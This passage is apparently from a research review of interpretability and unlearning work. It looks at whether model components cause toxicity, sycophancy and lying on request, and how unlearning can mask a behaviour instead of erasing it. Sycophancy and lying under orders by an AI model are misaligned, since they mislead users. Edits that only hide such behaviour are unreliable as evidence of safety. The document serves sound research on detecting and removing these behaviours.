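The random removal raised perplexity more in every model and hardly changed toxicity, so general damage can't explain the drop in toxicity. This is good evidence that the models use the subspace when they write toxic text. But about half of the toxicity remained, so they don't fully depend on it. The rest may come from attention heads, which the method doesn't edit, or from directions that the list of bad words missed. Removing a larger subspace lowered toxicity further but raised perplexity. In Mistral-7B, editing every layer from the second onward raised perplexity from 7.5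 to 231.7, while starting one layer later raised it only to 9.7.

The claim that all layers share one toxic subspace is weaker. To support it, Duan and colleagues took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100, added it to activations at the first and last layers, and converted the results into tokens. Toxic words ranked highest at both layers. But the conversion multiplies every activation by the same output matrix, so adding a large enough multiple of a direction that converts to swear words will produce swear words at any layer, even if that layer doesn't use the direction.

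In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained a separate toxicity classifier at each of several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers' directions mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, although those from late layers agreed more. This is evidence against a single toxic direction throughout the model, but it doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because two classifiers can rely on different directions within one. Editing one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while editing three or more usually reduced it further.

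### Sycophancy in a single weight matrix

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, ICML 2026) reports a much more concentrated cause. The experiments covered eleven open chat models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, the strongest singular direction of one feed-forward weight matrix controlled how often the model sided with a user's mistaken opinion. A companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, reports that compressing this direction lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and that amplifying it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

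The behavior changed in both directions, which is stronger evidence than amplification alone. But the questions were forced choices, so simply damaging the model could lower agreement to about 50%. That could explain a drop of 31 points, though not one of 77.

Compressing a direction affects everything that uses it. The matrix (3 1; 1 3) from the discussion of rank truncation is the sum of a pattern with strength 4 and another with strength 2. Halving the stronger pattern gives (2 0; 0 2). The input (1, 1), which uses only that pattern, now produces (2, 2) instead of (4, 4). The output for (1, 0), which uses both patterns, also changes, from (3, 1) to (2, 0). If sycophancy depends on the first input and arithmetic on the second, the edit alters both behaviors.

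The models did lose other abilities when Noël compressed the direction strongly, and the losses were not proportional to the strength of the edit. Noël proposes a limit on the edit's strength α:

**|α| ≪ 1/SNR**

SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio calculated from the layer's weights, so a layer with a higher ratio tolerates only a smaller edit. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, so a loss isn't inevitable.

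The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where sycophancy was spread over many directions and the edit failed. The pattern of singular values in its weights had predicted this before any test of its behavior. Such a prediction would be useful if it worked for more models, but one exception is too few to tell whether it does.

### Easy to induce, hard to remove

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (*Gotta Catch them all*, 2026) measured sufficiency and necessity separately and got nearly opposite answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral prompt and three prompts that asked for different sycophantic characters. For each character, they subtracted the neutral activations from the sycophantic ones and found the eight directions that accounted for most of the difference.

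They tested sufficiency by adding the average difference along these directions to neutral runs and measuring how much of the character's behavior appeared. They tested necessity by removing the directions from sycophantic runs and measuring how far the model's predictions moved. They then subtracted the effect of removing random directions and expressed the result as a share of the effect of zeroing the whole layer.

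| Character | Behavior recovered by adding the directions | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and accommodating | 86% | 6.3% |
| Flattering | 98% | 0.8% |
| Avoiding conflict | 40% | 1.2% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly, but the design of their removal test could explain some of their result more simply. They removed the directions at one layer and only at the last token, and left the instruction to be sycophantic in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers could therefore read the sycophantic character again from earlier tokens. Noël's edit to a weight matrix acts on every token, which may be one reason it had a larger effect.

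### Does behavior on request share its causes with spontaneous behavior?

Researchers often look for a behavior's internal causes by asking the model to show the behavior, as they do when they build persona vectors. This could lead them to the parts of the model that follow the request rather than the parts that produce the behavior unprompted.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, provide the best evidence on this. To make models lie less when told to, they ask 25 general-knowledge questions in two versions, one requesting false answers and the other true ones. They measure the average size of each input j to a weight matrix under both conditions, n_F for false and n_T for true, and calculate

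**c_j = v·n_F − (1 − v)·n_T**

They set v to 0.27, so c_j is positive only if the input is at least about 2.7 times as large when the model is told to lie. They score each weight by its absolute value times c_j, then multiply the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix by 1 + α. This halves the weights at α = −0.5, deletes them at −1, and reverses their signs below −1.

Across five models, editing a selected 4% of the weights raised the share of honest answers under orders to lie from 63.0% to 84.9% on one benchmark and from 54.5% to 79.4% on another. On the first benchmark, the share was 77.4% with a system prompt demanding honesty and 78.7% with activation steering. Many of the selected weights had scores near zero, and editing only those gave 65.1%, so the improvement depended on the contrast between the two conditions. When a prompt asked for sexist answers, a separate edit against sexism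 lowered their rate from 57.9% to 24.3%.

The edit had no effect, however, on lies that models tell because they have an incentive to. It also made four models 8 to 29 points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, usually because they corrected the facts instead. The sexism edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.5 to 5.4 points and made two models worse at following harmless instructions about style. It also made Llama-3.1-8B more honest when ordered to lie, although none of the prompts used to build the edit mentioned lying.

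Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer that some of the weights they edit help the model carry out such orders in general. The effect of strengthening the weights is consistent with this. Multiplying them by 4 in Llama-3.1-8B increased lying by only about 12 points, less than just asking the model to lie, and reduced accuracy on neutral questions by 7 points. Weights that help a model follow an order to lie may have little effect when no such order is given.

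For sycophancy, the causes seem to overlap more. Jain and colleagues also wrote situations that should induce each of their three kinds of sycophancy without an instruction to play a character. A classifier trained to distinguish the kinds in one setting at first did poorly in the other. After the researchers subtracted a constant offset due to the instructions, accuracy reached 81.7% at one layer, compared with about 33% for guessing. The two settings therefore share much of their internal representation, but this result only shows what a classifier can read. Removing the shared part might not stop sycophancy in either setting.

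### Hiding a behavior behind a competitor

Removal can also seem to succeed when it has only strengthened something else. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain how ordinary unlearning can do this. Training that raises the loss on an unwanted token can lower that token's logit, but it can also raise the logit of another token that was already likely. In the following example, a model chooses between an insult and two harmless words. The last column shows what happens if the first harmless word later returns to its original logit.

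| | Insult | First harmless word | Second harmless word | Probability of insult | Probability after the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 3 | 2 | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| Competitor raised | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5% | 58% |
| Insult lowered | −0.3 | 2 | 2 | 5% | 5% |

Both edits look equally good until the competitor weakens. A new kind of prompt or some unrelated fine-tuning might be enough to weaken it.

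To discourage this, Sondej and colleagues tried training on the unwanted token's logit minus the average of all logits. Raising one competitor barely changes that difference, because the average covers the whole vocabulary. The method sometimes outperformed the usual loss but was unreliable across datasets. They also tried allowing only updates that shrank weights or activations, but a smaller weight doesn't necessarily mean a capability is gone.

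Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. An earlier explanation was that it reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of a few toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in four models by giving the 256 most toxic neurons the activations they had after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

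DPO left the value vectors almost unchanged and slightly shifted the activations of neurons throughout the model. Some neurons that promoted toxicity did so less, and some that counteracted it did so more. Yang and colleagues copied these shifts into the original models, which gave the following toxicity scores.

| | Original | Less push toward toxicity | Also more push against it | Actual DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
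| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.465 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.337 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.307 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

In GPT-2, most of the reduction in toxicity came from weaker toxic signals. In Llama, most of it came from a stronger opposing signal that masked the toxic ones. The split might have looked different if the researchers had added the shifts in the opposite order. Copying the shifts could also beat DPO because the researchers left out the many neurons that DPO had moved toward toxicity.

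Atil and colleagues argue that unlearning should weaken the toxic directions themselves, since DPO mostly bypasses them. They fine-tuned models until activations on toxic text had only a small component along the toxic direction at each of nine layers, while keeping activations on ordinary text close to the original. Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% across four models, compared with 2% to 3% when they reused an unlearning objective designed for dangerous knowledge. But the drop alone doesn't show that anything has been erased, because activations can still carry toxicity along directions other than these nine.

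### Tests that separate these cases

A researcher can start by varying a part's strength in equal steps on both sides of its normal value, for example by multiplying it by 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. This avoids comparing a tenfold increase with a single removal. If the part is the main cause of a behavior, the behavior should decrease at multipliers below 1 and increase at multipliers above 1. If it increases above 1 but hardly decreases below 1, the model probably has another way to produce it. If fluency declines at the same multipliers that change the behavior, the change may be due to damage to the model.

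Researchers can check for general damage by repeating the steps with random vectors, but a random change can be too mild a control, as it was in the GPT-2 task vector experiment. A stricter control is a vector for an unrelated trait, built from similar prompts and scaled until it shifts the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as the original vector does. If the unrelated vector reduces the behavior just as much, the original vector isn't specific to that behavior.

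New prompts should differ in more than wording. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built their edit from one prompt format. On other single-turn formats, four edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time on average, but in conversations with several turns, two of the four were less honest than before the edit. Some prompts should also give the model a reason to produce the behavior without asking for it, because these show whether the model does so on its own or only when told to.

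Researchers should test removal separately, without a safety prompt or a strengthened alternative, since either could suppress the behavior itself. They should remove the part at every token, first alone and then together with other suspected parts, because one path can still produce the behavior when another is removed. Comparing the unwanted token's logit with the average logit, as well as checking its probability, helps show whether a competing token has merely overtaken it.

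Finally, researchers can try to bring the behavior back. Prompting is an easy first test, and it has restored traits after inoculation prompting, but fine-tuning is usually a more demanding test. Almost all the unlearning methods that Sondej and colleagues tried raised the loss on the unwanted material, but a little retraining typically restored the original performance immediately. Their explanation is that unlearning switches off the responsible circuits, and training can't erase circuits that are switched off. Their method therefore keeps retraining a copy of the model on the unwanted material, which reactivates the circuits, and uses the copy to work out what to erase in the original. This made knowledge and skills harder to recover, but it did not help when the target was a tendency toward cruelty.

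Quick relearning doesn't by itself show that a model kept a behavior, because a capable model may learn a simple behavior quickly even if it never had it. Researchers should therefore give the same retraining to a model that never showed the behavior and compare how quickly the two learn. For knowledge, Sondej and colleagues point to a cleaner test by Deeb and Roger, who retrain a model on some of the facts it was supposed to forget and then ask it about others. If the model can now recall those other facts, which weren't in the retraining data, they were still in its weights.
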